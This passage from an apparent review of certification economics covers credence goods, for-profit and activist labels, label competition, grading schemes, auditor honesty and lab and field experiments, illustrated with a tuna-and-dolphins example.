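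Because their aims differ, the two certifiers would set different standards for Company A on its own, though this is again an illustration and not the paper's model. An activist would set a standard of 1, the highest that A can bear. A for-profit certifier would set 0.5 and take the 0.25 that A has left.

Whether the for-profit standard is worse than the activist's depends on how much quality is worth to others besides the buyers. Buyers value quality at *s* and it costs *s*² to provide, so the market gains most at 0.5. The for-profit certifier picks that level because it keeps the whole gain. At the activist's standard of 1, the market gains nothing because the cost equals what buyers are willing to pay. That standard is right only if each unit of quality is worth as much to everyone else, including the dolphins, as it is to the people who eat the tuna. Someone who thinks it is worth half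 as much should want a standard of 0.75.

### When profit makes the label false

All of these certifiers are truthful, even if they reveal very little. Mahenc examines when a certifier would rather lie. His certifier puts some weight on its own revenue and some on social welfare. Many competing firms pay it a fee, and it labels their goods green or brown. Buyers look at the label and the market price, which should be higher for green goods because they cost more to make. The certifier's fee affects that price, so a certifier that wants to lie can use the fee to make the price of a brown good match what buyers expect for a green one.

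He finds that certification can be honest only if the certifier gives more weight to welfare than to revenue. Otherwise no price can separate green goods from brown, because the certifier would always want to charge the green price for brown goods too.

The first tuna example shows roughly when a certifier would be tempted to lie. A clean firm would pay up to 3 per can for a true label, and a dirty firm would pay up to 5 for a false one. The true label adds 3 per can to welfare and the false one adds nothing. Let *w* be the certifier's weight on revenue and 1 − *w* its weight on welfare. Honesty is then worth 3*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 to the certifier and lying is worth 5*w*, so it lies if *w* is above 0.6. This threshold depends on the numbers chosen and on leaving prices out. In Mahenc's model it is one half.

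The lie also depends on buyers' optimism. Mahenc shows that when the certifier cares only about revenue, green and brown goods sell at the same price if buyers start out optimistic enough about quality. These buyers know that the label is worthless, but they buy because they think the product is probably all right anyway.

Mahenc's main example is organic food in the United States, where newspapers reported that large food companies were pressing for a wider definition of "organic". A certifier that depends on an industry's growth can let more products in by loosening the standard, without falsifying any tests, and most shoppers won't read the new standard. Researchers have also tested in the field what happens when companies pay their own auditors.

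### A standard written by the industry

Baron (2011), in *Credence attributes, voluntary organizations, and social pressure*, models companies that set up their own organisation to guarantee a credence attribute. Some consumers will pay extra for the attribute, and citizens, often through activist groups, can pressure companies that don't supply it. The organisation chooses the standard before the companies compete. Baron finds that larger organisations set lower standards and that social pressure raises standards.

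The club of tuna companies behaves the same way. If it had only A and B to please, it would choose a standard of about 0.44. Adding C lowers the standard to 0.32, and admitting D as well would lower it to 0.2. An industry body that covers nearly every company has probably set a weak standard to get them to join.

Now suppose campaigners pressure dirty companies, so that each unit of quality saves a company 0.25 in lost time and bad press. Quality is then worth 1.25*s* to a member instead of *s*. The same three companies join, but the club's best standard rises from 0.32 to about 0.39, and total quality rises from 0.95 to about 1.18. An activist can therefore tighten a standard it did not help write.

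That is much less than the 1.6 the activist could get with its own label, but an activist's label has to compete with other labels. In 1993 Greenpeace, the World Wildlife Fund and other groups started the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood. A year later the American Forest and Paper Association created a more flexible scheme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. Fischer and Lyon report that activist groups ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* in 2005 calling the industry's scheme the "Same-old Forest Industry". By about 2012 the Forest Stewardship Council had certified 143 million hectares, while the industry's scheme and others under the same umbrella had certified 232 million.

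If the club offers the tuna companies its 0.32 label alongside the activist's 0.8 label, A makes 0.22 with the club's label and 0.16 with the activist's, and B makes 0.19 instead of nothing. Both switch to the club's label, and total quality falls from 1.6 to 0.95. The activist could win A back by lowering its standard to about 0.68, but the total would still be about 1.32. Fischer and Lyon prove that competition between labels can lower total quality even when both labels are perfectly accurate and buyers understand them. An activist should therefore expect a strict label to attract a weaker rival, and the total quality with a rival label is a better guide to what the activist can achieve than the total without one.

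### A pass mark, a scale or a list of the worst

The activist also has to decide how much detail to publish. The Forest Stewardship Council's label is pass-or-fail. LEED rates buildings at four levels, from Certified to Platinum, and the AI Safety Index gives AI developers letter grades. Other activists name only the worst offenders.

The table shows what each of the four tuna companies would do if buyers pay for the quality they can infer from the activist's report.

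| What the activist publishes | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Two grades, at 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Exact scores | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Names of all companies below 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The pass mark gets the most improvement from firms A and B but leaves C and D unchanged. C could reach 0.3 quite cheaply, but nobody would reward it for doing so. The pass mark also gives A no reason to go past 0.8.

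Exact scores give every company a reason to improve, but they lead to less total improvement than a pass mark. With exact scores, A stops at 0.5, where one more step costs as much as it brings in. It would earn nothing for 0.5 under the pass mark, so it goes on to 0.8. The activist can keep up this pressure only by keeping the scores secret. *Coarse Grades* points out that certifiers with pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep exact test results confidential. The companies would prefer exact scores because their total profit would be 0.60 instead of 0.16.

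Whether participation is voluntary also matters. The voluntary Energy Star label on American appliances shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, while the EnergyGuide label, which the law requires on large appliances, gives the actual consumption. A company that expects a poor score can stay out of a voluntary scheme. Activists who grade companies without asking them avoid this problem, as long as they can get the information.

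A scale with a few grades can reach the weaker companies, but a badly placed lower grade is worse than none. If the activist kept its mark at 0.8 and added a second grade at 0.4 to encourage C, A and B would both drop to the lower grade because that is more profitable. All three would end up at 0.4, for a total of 1.2. A and B stay in the top grade only if the two marks add up to no more than 0.8, so each 0.1 added to the lower mark reduces the highest possible upper mark by 0.1.

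*A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition* (Fischer and Lyon, 2016) finds the same one-for-one trade-off in a model with two types of company, one of which can improve more cheaply. Several grades become more attractive to both activists and industry bodies when many companies have high costs and the gap between the two types is wide. With a second company like D in the example, two grades would beat the pass mark by 1.8 to 1.6. If the industry responds to the activist's graded label with one of its own, the environment always gets less protection than the activist's label would provide alone, whereas competition between two pass marks can increase protection.

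Naming the worst companies puts pressure on those at the bottom. If the activist names every company below 0.2, even D finds it worthwhile to reach 0.2, but A has no reason to go further, although it could do so at little cost. Naming only the lowest-ranked company doesn't create more pressure. If being named costs a company 0.2, D won't go above 0.2 to avoid it, so the other three can avoid being named by going just above 0.2. A list of the worst makes sense if the activist thinks the first improvements matter most, for example because they end the deliberate killing of dolphins.

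### Who orders the test

An activist usually investigates a company on behalf of buyers without being asked, while a company that wants a label requests the test itself. *Certification in Concentrated Markets* (Stahl and Strausz, 2012) shows that these two arrangements lead to different games, even if the test is the same and always right.

The model starts from a market for lemons, where only bad products would be sold if there were no certification. A monopoly certifier that can't be bribed decides whether to offer its test to sellers or to buyers, and at what price.

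Suppose there are 90 sellers. Of these, 36 have a good product that is worth 10 and costs 6 to make, and the other 54 have a bad one that is worth 2 and costs nothing to make. If sellers order the test, the certifier charges 4 for it. The 36 good sellers buy the test and sell their products for 10, while the bad sellers skip it and sell theirs for 2. Every product is sold, and the certifier earns 144.

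If buyers order the test, they use it to check sellers who ask for a high price. Say that good sellers ask for 8 and a test costs 1.50. In equilibrium 12 of the bad sellers also ask for 8, and buyers test three in four of the products at that price:

- A bad seller who asks for 8 gets it one time in four, which averages 2, the same as selling honestly.
- A buyer who sees a price of 8 has a 75% chance of getting a good product, which makes it worth 8 on average. Testing first also leaves the buyer with nothing on average, so buyers don't mind whether they test.

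Buyers order 36 tests, as many as the sellers did, but 9 of them are on bad products, which then go unsold. The lost trade is worth 18. The certifier earns 54, and even at its most profitable prices it would earn only 96.

Stahl and Strausz conclude that the better-informed side, the seller, should order the test, and they say this also holds when sellers choose their quality. A label that companies apply for therefore avoids the cheating that survives when an activist inspects at random. But the certifier in their model is honest whoever pays, so the result doesn't account for the danger that Mahenc describes. A seller who orders the test usually pays for it too. A group that lets companies apply for its label but covers the costs from donations might avoid both problems, if it can raise enough money.

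### When the test makes mistakes

Errors lower the standard that an activist can sustain more than one might expect. Suppose the activist tests all four tuna companies for free and gets one result in five wrong, whether or not the company meets the standard. If A and B meet the standard and C and D don't, a can with the label has an 80% chance of meeting it and a can without the label has a 20% chance, so buyers pay 0.8*s* for the first and 0.2*s* for the second.

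A company that meets the standard gets the label four times in five and earns 0.68*s* on average. A company that ignores it gets the label one time in five and still earns 0.32*s*. Meeting the standard therefore adds only 0.36*s*, down from *s* with a perfect test. B will now accept a standard of at most 0.36/1.25, or about 0.29. Setting the standard at that limit gives the highest possible total quality, about 0.58, down from 1.6 with a perfect test.

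The errors do this much damage because they reduce both what buyers pay for the label and how much a company's conduct affects whether it gets one. Fischer and Lyon cite a 2011 model by Mason in which a noisy label can raise or lower welfare, depending on the test's accuracy and cost.

Companies may not mind noisy certification. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025) models two sellers who compete on price and whose quality is fixed. If both products are equally good and an accurate test shows this, the sellers undercut each other until neither makes a profit. A noisy test might rate one product above the other, which lets the higher-rated seller charge more. But noise also makes products that differ in quality look more alike, which reduces profits. The second effect is stronger if buyers care only about average quality, but the first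 can be stronger if buyers particularly hate being disappointed.

In Shapiro and Vu's laboratory markets, sellers generally earned more with noisy tests than with accurate ones, especially when their products were similar in quality. Similar companies in an industry may therefore have little reason to help an activist improve its tests, even if none of them has anything to hide.

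## Experiments with sellers, buyers and auditors

The models assume that sellers, buyers and certifiers understand their market and look after their own interests, and experiments can check whether real people do. An activist's reports make companies cleaner only if the activist is honest, buyers believe the reports and act on them, and companies then find clean production worth its cost. Nearly every experiment tests only some of these conditions.

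### Four remedies in a market for repairs

Dulleck and colleagues ran the first large laboratory experiment on credence goods, with 936 students. It concerns expert services such as car repair rather than labels, but it compares four common remedies for hidden quality under the same conditions.

The students played for 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four customers. In each round, each customer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the seller found out which. A big repair cost the seller 6 and a small one cost 2. A repair that solved the problem was worth 10 to the customer, and a small repair for a big problem was worth nothing. The seller posted a price for each repair, and the customer then decided whether to trade. If the customer declined, the seller and customer each got 1.6.

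The experiment switched four rules on and off in all 16 combinations:

- Under liability, the seller had to solve the problem.
- Under verifiability, the customer could see which repair he got, so the seller couldn't do the small one and bill for the big one.
- Under reputation, customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- Under competition, customers could compare the prices of all four sellers and choose one.

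| Rules in force | Customers who traded | Share of the possible gains from trade achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 14% |
| Competition and liability | 99% | 92% |

Liability made by far the biggest difference. Reputation brought in more customers and cut the rate of overcharging from 88% to 62%, but the rise in total gains from 18% to 27% could be due to chance. Competition lowered prices by about 2 and attracted more customers, but sellers kept doing small repairs for customers with big problems. Without any rules, customers earned an average of 1.00 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out of the market.

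In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability. A seller who earns the same margin on both repairs has no reason to do the wrong one, and customers who can see the prices should insist on equal margins. But only about 4% of the posted prices gave equal margins, and about 95% made the small repair more profitable. As a result, 60% of customers with a big problem got the small repair, even though they knew which repair they had paid for.

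The theory was also too pessimistic about people. It predicted that nobody would trade without rules, yet 27% of sellers did the right repair in all 16 rounds, even though cheating would have earned them more.

Liability works only if someone notices that the seller failed, as these customers did. In the treatments without liability, they traded 57% of the time after an adequate repair and 32% after an inadequate one. Tuna buyers can't tell whether dolphins were killed, so a liability rule for a credence attribute needs an outsider to find the failure first. The poor result for verifiability also suggests that an outsider's true account of what a company did may not help buyers much if they can't judge whether it was enough.

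### A certifier's word against the seller's

Cason and Gangadharan (2002), in *Environmental Labeling and Incomplete Consumer Information in Laboratory Markets*, tested certification in a market where sellers chose how clean a product to offer and buyers couldn't see this before they bought. Without any signal, the market supplied too few clean goods. Letting sellers build reputations, or make claims that nobody checked, sometimes increased the number. The only reliable remedy was a third party that charged sellers a fee to certify their claims.

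Buyers in this market learned the quality of each product after buying it, and the experimenters set how much money quality was worth to buyers. The goods were therefore more like tuna that tastes good, which buyers can judge for themselves, than tuna caught without harming dolphins, which they can't check. Reputation didn't reliably improve quality even though buyers could punish a seller who had cheated them, so it should achieve less when buyers never find out.

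Etilé and Teyssier (2012), in *Signaling Corporate Social Responsibility*, removed both features. They ran 22 sessions at the Sorbonne in Paris, with 440 people in all. In each session, eight sellers and twelve buyers traded a virtual good for 20 rounds. Each unit cost at least 20 to make. A seller could choose a higher cost, and the extra went to a real charity such as the Red Cross. Buyers knew this but never learned how much any unit had raised.

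The donation was therefore a credence attribute, like dolphin safety. Nobody told the participants how much to value a donation, so any premium they paid came from their own wish to help the charities.

Etilé and Teyssier compared four versions of the market. In one, buyers saw only prices. In another, a certifier that made no mistakes allowed a label only on goods that raised at least 5 for charity. In the other two, any seller could use the label, and the computer exposed each false claim with a probability of one in three by posting a warning next to the offer. They meant this exposure to represent pressure from activists, campaign groups and the media. The last version also gave each seller a fixed letter from A to H, so buyers could remember who had cheated.

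The following averages leave out the first five rounds, when prices were still settling.

| What buyers saw | Sales with the label | Price with / without label | Donation with / without label | Donation per unit, all goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices only | – | – / 22.50 | – / 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Certified label | 28% | 27.39 / 21.31 | 5.18 / 0.05 | 1.50 |
| Free claims, some exposed | 93% | 23.53 / 22.57 | 0.59 / 0.27 | 0.57 |
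| Free claims, some exposed, known sellers | 65% | 23.16 / 20.24 | 0.66 / 0.01 | 0.43 |

Certification nearly quadrupled the average donation, and no other version raised it significantly. Buyers paid about 6.1 more for a certified unit than for an uncertified one, and about 5.1 of that went to charity. When sellers made their own claims under a known letter, buyers paid 2.9 more for the label, and less than 0.7 of that 2.9 went to charity.

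Several results fit the theory of certification well. Sellers who earned the label gave 5.18 on average, hardly more than the minimum, so a pass mark gave them little reason to go further. Uncertified goods became dirtier than goods in the market with no label. Most buyers still chose uncertified goods, and those who paid for the label tended to be the more generous ones. Before the market opened, everyone could give away part of a sum of 50. For each extra 10 that a buyer gave, the certified share of his or her purchases was about 15 percentage points higher.

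The result on investment is weaker than the rise in donations suggests. Certified offers made up 45% of all offers but only 28% of sales, so an uncertified offer sold about twice as many units as a certified one. The wider margin on certified goods didn't quite make up for this, and sellers who cared only about money would have done slightly better without the label. Some sellers seem to have paid for the label because they wanted to give. Sellers who had been more generous before the market opened were more likely to offer certified goods. Etilé and Teyssier assigned the roles at random, so their sellers were on average as generous as their buyers. A tuna company that answers to shareholders may be less generous than its customers.

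An earlier experiment by Rode and colleagues, which Etilé and Teyssier describe, tested only whether buyers would pay more for ethical conduct. Six buyers faced three sellers who could set prices but couldn't change their conduct. Two sellers always sold the cheap product, while every sale by the third sent a fixed donation to a group fighting child labour. Buyers bought the cheapest product when they couldn't tell the products apart, but many paid extra when there was a label.

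### What random exposure achieved

The two versions with exposure come closest to a laboratory test of Feddersen and Gilligan's activist, and exposure failed in both. When sellers were anonymous, almost all of them used the label, and donations were no higher than in a market without a label.

Buyers bought less from sellers whom the computer exposed. An exposed seller got 8.8% of that round's sales on average, compared with 13.7% for one that wasn't exposed. Among offers priced at 25 or more, where a claim could have been true, the shares were 2.1% and 4.7%, so exposure cut a seller's sales in that price range by more than half.

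That was still too little to make honesty more profitable than cheating. Certified goods mostly sold for 26, and at that price an honest seller earns 1 per unit and a cheat earns 6. Even if the computer had exposed the cheat every time, the cheat would have kept about 44% of its sales and earned roughly 2.7 times as much as the honest seller. With a one-in-three chance of exposure, honesty would have been more profitable only at a price above about 47. This calculation is rough because it assumes that exposed and unexposed offers differed only in the warning, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were well off.

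So the experiment is consistent with Feddersen and Gilligan's argument, which requires the loss from exposure to exceed the saving from dirty production. In the experiment, the cleaner method took most of the seller's margin. The tuna company was much easier to deter because it kept 8 of its 10 per can when it fished cleanly. The result does show how easily a cleaner method can be so expensive that no amount of exposure would make an industry adopt it.

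Buyers also didn't punish sellers for past exposure. When sellers kept their letters, those exposed in one round got 10.8% of sales in the next, slightly more than the 8.8% that went to the others, and the difference could easily be chance. Sellers reacted more than buyers did. In the round after being exposed, they were a little less likely to use the label and asked about 2.4 less for labelled goods. An activist who expects one exposé to damage a company for years is assuming that buyers will hold it against the company, which these buyers didn't do even minutes later.

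Buyers were also less careful than those in the models. With anonymous sellers, 46% of labelled goods sold at a price of 21. Production alone cost 20, so a unit at that price could have raised at most 1 for charity, and buyers could have worked out that the label was false. Total profits in this version were 8% higher than in the market without labels. Etilé and Teyssier attribute this to a halo effect, in which buyers thought better of a product because it had a label, even though the label was uninformative. The evidence for the effect is mixed. They find the rise in profits significant after allowing for participants' generosity, but the rise in average prices from 22.50 to 23.53 could be chance.

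Etilé and Teyssier counted the version with known sellers as a separating equilibrium in their 2012 working paper, but in the published article, *Signaling Corporate Social Responsibility* (2016), they conclude that only certification produced one. The definition had changed. The working paper's definition required only that labelled goods be significantly better than unlabelled ones, and a donation of 0.66 is better than 0.01. The article's definition required the label to signal quality above the standard, which was 5. The later definition is more useful to a shopper, who wants to know whether tuna is dolphin-safe rather than whether it is slightly better than the tuna beside it.

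A random warning is also a poor substitute for an activist. Unlike the computer that issued the warnings, activists spend money, care who buys what, and can concentrate on one seller. The computer exposed only false claims, so a seller who donated nothing and made no claim was safe. Real campaigners often target companies that have claimed nothing, as the Earth Island Institute did with StarKist. Because the warnings were always true, the experiment couldn't test whether buyers would believe a campaigner with an agenda.

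### When buyers know little about the harm

A seller's donation to charity is an optional benefit, but dirty production more often harms somebody outside the deal. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) built a laboratory market around such harm. Sellers could make a product cheaply, which took money from participants outside the trade, or pay more to avoid this harm.

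One experiment tested whether buyers pay for clean conduct and whether sellers then provide it. In Switzerland, many sellers and buyers persistently avoided the harmful product, and the harmless one sold at a premium. This generally remained true when sellers faced more competition and when buyers had only limited information about the products.

The result for limited information looks more hopeful than Etilé and Teyssier's, where sellers donated very little once buyers could see only prices. The results probably differ because a premium for harmless goods can last only if at least some buyers can tell them apart, and buyers in Paris could not do this without a certifier. People may also feel more strongly about not hurting a stranger than about helping a charity. If so, an activist who reports harm has an easier job than one who certifies good works, though neither experiment was designed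 to compare the two.

A second study compared Swiss and Chinese participants. Both groups showed about the same concern for others in decisions outside a market, but harmful production was significantly more common in the Chinese markets. In both countries, people cared less about the harm when shopping than when making a similar choice on their own. A survey that asks people whether they care about dolphins may therefore overstate what they will pay in a shop to protect them.

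This is one of the few results here with a recorded replication. FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt, from 2019, with a successful result. Bartling also led that study, so it isn't fully independent. The 2019 study also found that people were only slightly less willing to avoid the harm when it was spread over many victims instead of falling on a few, which matters because much of the damage from dirty production, such as air pollution, is spread over many people.

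The certification experiments support each other, although no comparable replication of them stands out. Cason and Gangadharan paid buyers according to the quality of what they bought and showed them that quality afterwards, while Etilé and Teyssier did neither. Both pairs found that a certifier worked reliably and that sellers' own claims didn't.

### Labels on real shelves

Laboratory subjects know that researchers are watching them, and they spend money they have just received. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for the Fair Trade Label*, instead studied ordinary shoppers in 26 stores of an American grocery chain. They put a Fair Trade label on the two most popular coffees and compared sales with those under a generic placebo label that said nothing about how the growers were treated.

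Sales of the two coffees were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label. When the researchers raised the price of the more expensive coffee by 8%, its sales held steady, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% after a 9% increase.

A 10% rise in sales covers only a small increase in costs. A tuna company that earns 10 per can could spend about 0.90 more on each can before the label left it worse off, but clean fishing in the earlier example costs 2, so the company would also have to raise its price. People who bought the more expensive coffee would apparently have accepted a higher price, but a 9% price rise on the cheaper coffee reduces revenue by about 24%. Demand for the label will therefore be less useful to an activist who wants to change the companies that sell to thrifty shoppers, and those companies may well sell the most.

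The experiment is strong evidence that some shoppers pay for a credence attribute with their own money. It is weaker evidence about belief, because sales figures can't separate shoppers who distrusted the label from those who didn't care about coffee growers. The study doesn't test investment, since the experimenters changed what was on the label and not what happened on the farm. It also covers only good news about a product, and a report that a brand mistreats its growers might drive away more people than a good label attracts.

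Another field experiment concerns how buyers come to believe a label. In *Melons as Lemons*, Bai (2023) gave watermelon sellers in China either a cheap sticker or an expensive mark, cut into the rind by laser, to identify their better fruit. Only the sellers with the laser mark offered higher quality and made larger profits.

Bai argues that if customers assume every melon is mediocre, a seller who offers better fruit waits a long time for the reward, so most sellers don't bother. The market can stay stuck like this even though customers would gladly pay for good melons. An expensive mark persuades some customers to try a seller's melons, and they then learn that the fruit is good.

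This supports part of Heijnen's argument that visible spending can make a message credible, and it shows sellers improving their product in response. But sweetness is an experience quality, which buyers can judge by eating the melon, so the laser mark only had to persuade them to try one. Customers can't tell whether tuna is dolphin-safe even after eating it, so they would have to rely entirely on the same mark on a can.

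### Auditors in Gujarat

The certifiers described so far were all honest by design. The theory in the previous section suggests that certifiers may be dishonest when the companies they judge pay them, and a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this.

Factories there that are likely to pollute heavily must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Traditionally each factory chose its own auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years and with 473 factories. About half kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the experiment made several changes together:

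- Chance decided which auditor went to which factory.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the factory.
- Independent technicians went back to some of the factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings clustered just below the limit, which honest measurements would not do.

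A pass from such an auditor gave buyers almost no information. Without any report, the chance that a factory kept to the limit was 41%. Even if every factory that the auditors failed really was over the limit, a pass would have raised that chance to only about 44%.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. If the same reduction is applied to the particulate figures, a factory that passed would have an 80% chance of being within the limit. Some auditors worked under both arrangements and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the change can't have come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

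The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This is the best experimental evidence that honest certification makes companies invest in conduct that outsiders can't easily see.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one mattered, which makes its results hard to apply to activists. An activist who takes no money from companies already has one part of the package, but it usually chooses its own targets, and outsiders rarely repeat its measurements. If the repeat visits caused most of the improvement in Gujarat, then independence from industry isn't enough, and an activist would be more trustworthy if it paid outsiders to check a random sample of its findings.

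The factories' customers also played no part in this chain. The reports went to a regulator that could punish or even close a factory. A company that would clean up to avoid closure might not do so to keep a tenth of its customers.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports a related experiment in Gujarat that roughly doubled how often the regulator inspected certain factories, with the extra visits chosen at random. The factories complied only slightly better. When inspectors chose which factories to visit, they found more of the extreme polluters, which the regulator was likely to punish. Random assignment is therefore a good way to match auditors with factories, because it prevents collusion, but it may be a poor way to decide which factories to visit. An activist with a small budget and a talent for finding violations probably shouldn't choose its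 targets at random, although buyers will then learn less from its silence about other companies.

### The experiment that nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have tested the whole chain with an activist as certifier. The table shows which links the experiments did test.

| Experiment | Do buyers believe the information? | Do buyers pay for clean conduct? | Is the certifier honest? | Do sellers invest? |
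|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cason and Gangadharan | Tested | Experimenters set the value | Honest by design | Tested |
| Etilé and Teyssier | Tested | Tested | Honest by design | Tested |
| Bartling and colleagues | Not the main question | Tested | No certifier | Tested |
| Hainmueller and colleagues | Only together with payment | Tested | Taken as given | Not tested |
| Bai | Tested | Tested, for taste | Sellers marked their own fruit | Tested |
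| Duflo and colleagues | No buyers | No buyers | Tested | Tested |

Only one of these experiments has a corruptible certifier, and it has no buyers. The experiments with buyers have an honest certifier or none. The 2025 laboratory markets with noisy tests, described in the previous section, come slightly closer to combining buyers with a corruptible certifier, because the certifier could be wrong. But its errors were random, and buyers can allow for random errors more easily than for the bias of a certifier who wants a particular answer.

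Activists took part in one large field experiment. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) arranged for volunteers across China to complain about factories that had broken pollution limits. They randomly assigned each factory to receive a public complaint on social media, a private complaint, or none. Public complaints substantially reduced violations and emissions, and private ones had a smaller effect. When they added likes and reposts to a public complaint, regulators put more effort into the case.

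This is good evidence that publicity gives campaigners power over companies. It doesn't test the hardest part of an activist's job as a certifier, which is being believed, because the volunteers' complaints cited violations already recorded in official monitoring data. The pressure also came through the state. The complaints weren't addressed to shoppers, who can't see which factory made the steel in their washing machines.

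A small change to Etilé and Teyssier's market would allow a direct test. One more participant could play an activist who loses money for every unit sold without a donation. In each round she would choose one seller to check and then tell the buyers anything she liked, true or false. In a second version she would have to show them what she had found, and in a third she could pay to send her message, as Heijnen's activist does. Comparing the three versions would show whether buyers discount a biased source by the right amount and whether sellers take the activist's threats seriously.

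Cost can't have prevented this, since Etilé and Teyssier paid 440 people an average of 23.20 euros each, or about 10,000 euros in total. A more likely reason is that economists who study certification usually want to compare existing certifiers, which mostly present themselves as neutral.

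## Observed effects and accuracy of corporate ratings and exposure

Activists have exposed thousands of companies, and rating agencies have graded thousands more. Economists can look up what those companies did next, but it is harder to know what they would have done anyway, because activists usually have a reason for choosing the companies they expose. Most studies therefore compare exposed companies with similar ones that nobody exposed.

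### Pay in Indonesian shoe factories

In 1992 *Harper's Magazine* printed the pay slip of an Indonesian woman who made Nike shoes. The labour activist Jeff Ballinger calculated that she earned about 14 cents an hour. Buyers can't tell from a shoe what its maker earned, so her pay was a credence attribute. The pay slip was evidence that others could check. Activists campaigned for much of the 1990s against Nike, Reebok and Adidas over their supplier factories.

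In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, Harrison and Scorse (2010) used data on individual factories to compare wage growth before and after activist campaigns began. They compared foreign-owned and exporting factories in the targeted industries and regions with other factories. If, for example, pay rose by 40% in the targeted factories and 25% in the others, the campaigns would account for the extra 15 percentage points, assuming pay in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

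The published study found that the campaigns led to large increases in real wages. It found no significant effect on employment, but profits and investment fell, and smaller factories became more likely to close. An earlier version, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), estimated that the campaigns and a doubling of the minimum wage together raised real pay for unskilled workers at targeted plants by 50%. It also found that new jobs at the surviving factories made up for the jobs lost in closures.

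The minimum wage is the most obvious alternative explanation for the wage gains, because it would have raised pay most in low-paying industries such as footwear even without activists. Comparing targeted factories with others subject to the same law removes much of this problem. Activists also chose famous brands, which had more to lose from bad publicity than unknown exporters, so the same campaign might achieve less elsewhere. Factories that closed have no later wages to record, so the measured gains cover only those that stayed open.

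I still think this is some of the best observational evidence that exposure changes conduct, because it measures what workers earned rather than a score awarded by activists.

### What happens after a bad grade

*How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied environmental ratings by KLD, an American agency that advised investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible companies. After KLD began rating many more companies, those that got a poor first rating improved their environmental performance more than companies with better ratings or none. Most of the difference came from companies that could improve cheaply or were in highly regulated industries.

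Bad performers tend to improve even if nobody rates them, though. Suppose every tuna company kills 100 dolphins in an average year, but luck makes it 80 in half of the years and 120 in the other half. An activist names the companies that killed 120. The next year they kill 100 on average, though none has changed its nets, and the companies that killed 80 rise to the same average. An economist who compares the two groups will see a gap of 40 dolphins disappear and may credit the activist with all of it.

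Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Researchers can account for it by comparing the named companies with others that did equally badly but weren't named. KLD's expansion provides part of that comparison, because the agency's decision to cover more companies determined which ones were rated and when. But whether a company's rating was poor still depended on its own record. The companies with the cheapest improvements available may also have been polluting unusually heavily for their size, and those companies would move furthest back toward the average.

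Regression to the mean is a bigger worry for a scorecard based on last year's events than for one based on a decade of them, so a rater can reduce the problem by judging a longer record. If luck shifts one year's figure by 20 in either direction, it typically shifts a five-year average by only about 9.

Newer evidence on ratings is less encouraging. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel (2024), in *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings*, studied changes in the ratings that the financial firm MSCI gives companies for their environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices. Funds with an ESG mandate reduced their holdings after a downgrade, but companies adjusted only their governance practices. A governance change such as adding a board committee costs less than an environmental one such as replacing a furnace, so a moderate loss of investors may be enough to prompt only the governance change.

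### Accused companies and their emissions

Ratings can cover companies that have made no claims about their conduct, but activists also often publicly accuse companies of making false claims. In *The Value of NGO Activism*, Brendel, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 1,211 such accusations that 329 activist groups made against 286 listed companies in 24 countries between 2011 and 2022. More than half concerned messages aimed at consumers, such as labels and advertisements.

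Activists were more likely to accuse larger companies and those with more press coverage. Nestlé received 77 accusations and Coca-Cola 70. In an average year, 1.8% of the companies in the wider comparison faced an accusation. The rate was about 3 percentage points higher in oil and gas and 4 points higher in consumer goods than in other industries.

Brendel and colleagues studied how activists' accusations that companies had misled the public about climate change affected those companies' emissions. They matched each accused company with up to three unaccused companies in the same industry that had been similar in size and carbon intensity (emissions divided by revenue) a year before the accusation. They then compared the two years before the accusation with the year of the accusation and the two years after it.

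| | Change relative to similar companies | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from the company's own operations, per unit of revenue | Down 7.6% to 9.4% | Partly rebounded |
| Emissions from the energy it buys, per unit of revenue | Down 9.8% to 11.3% | Still lower |

The accused companies weren't already on a different path before the accusations, which is evidence against both selection and regression to the mean. The rebound suggests that some companies made quick operational changes and put off the expensive ones. A company can run its most efficient plant more for a year, but cutting emissions permanently may require a new plant.

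However, only companies that have made climate claims can be accused of making false ones, and these companies may already have been planning to cut emissions. To account for this, the study controls for emissions targets and separates out companies that launched a climate programme at about the time of the accusation. Most of the fall in companies' own emissions came from companies that did not launch one then. The programmes may explain part of the fall in emissions from purchased energy.

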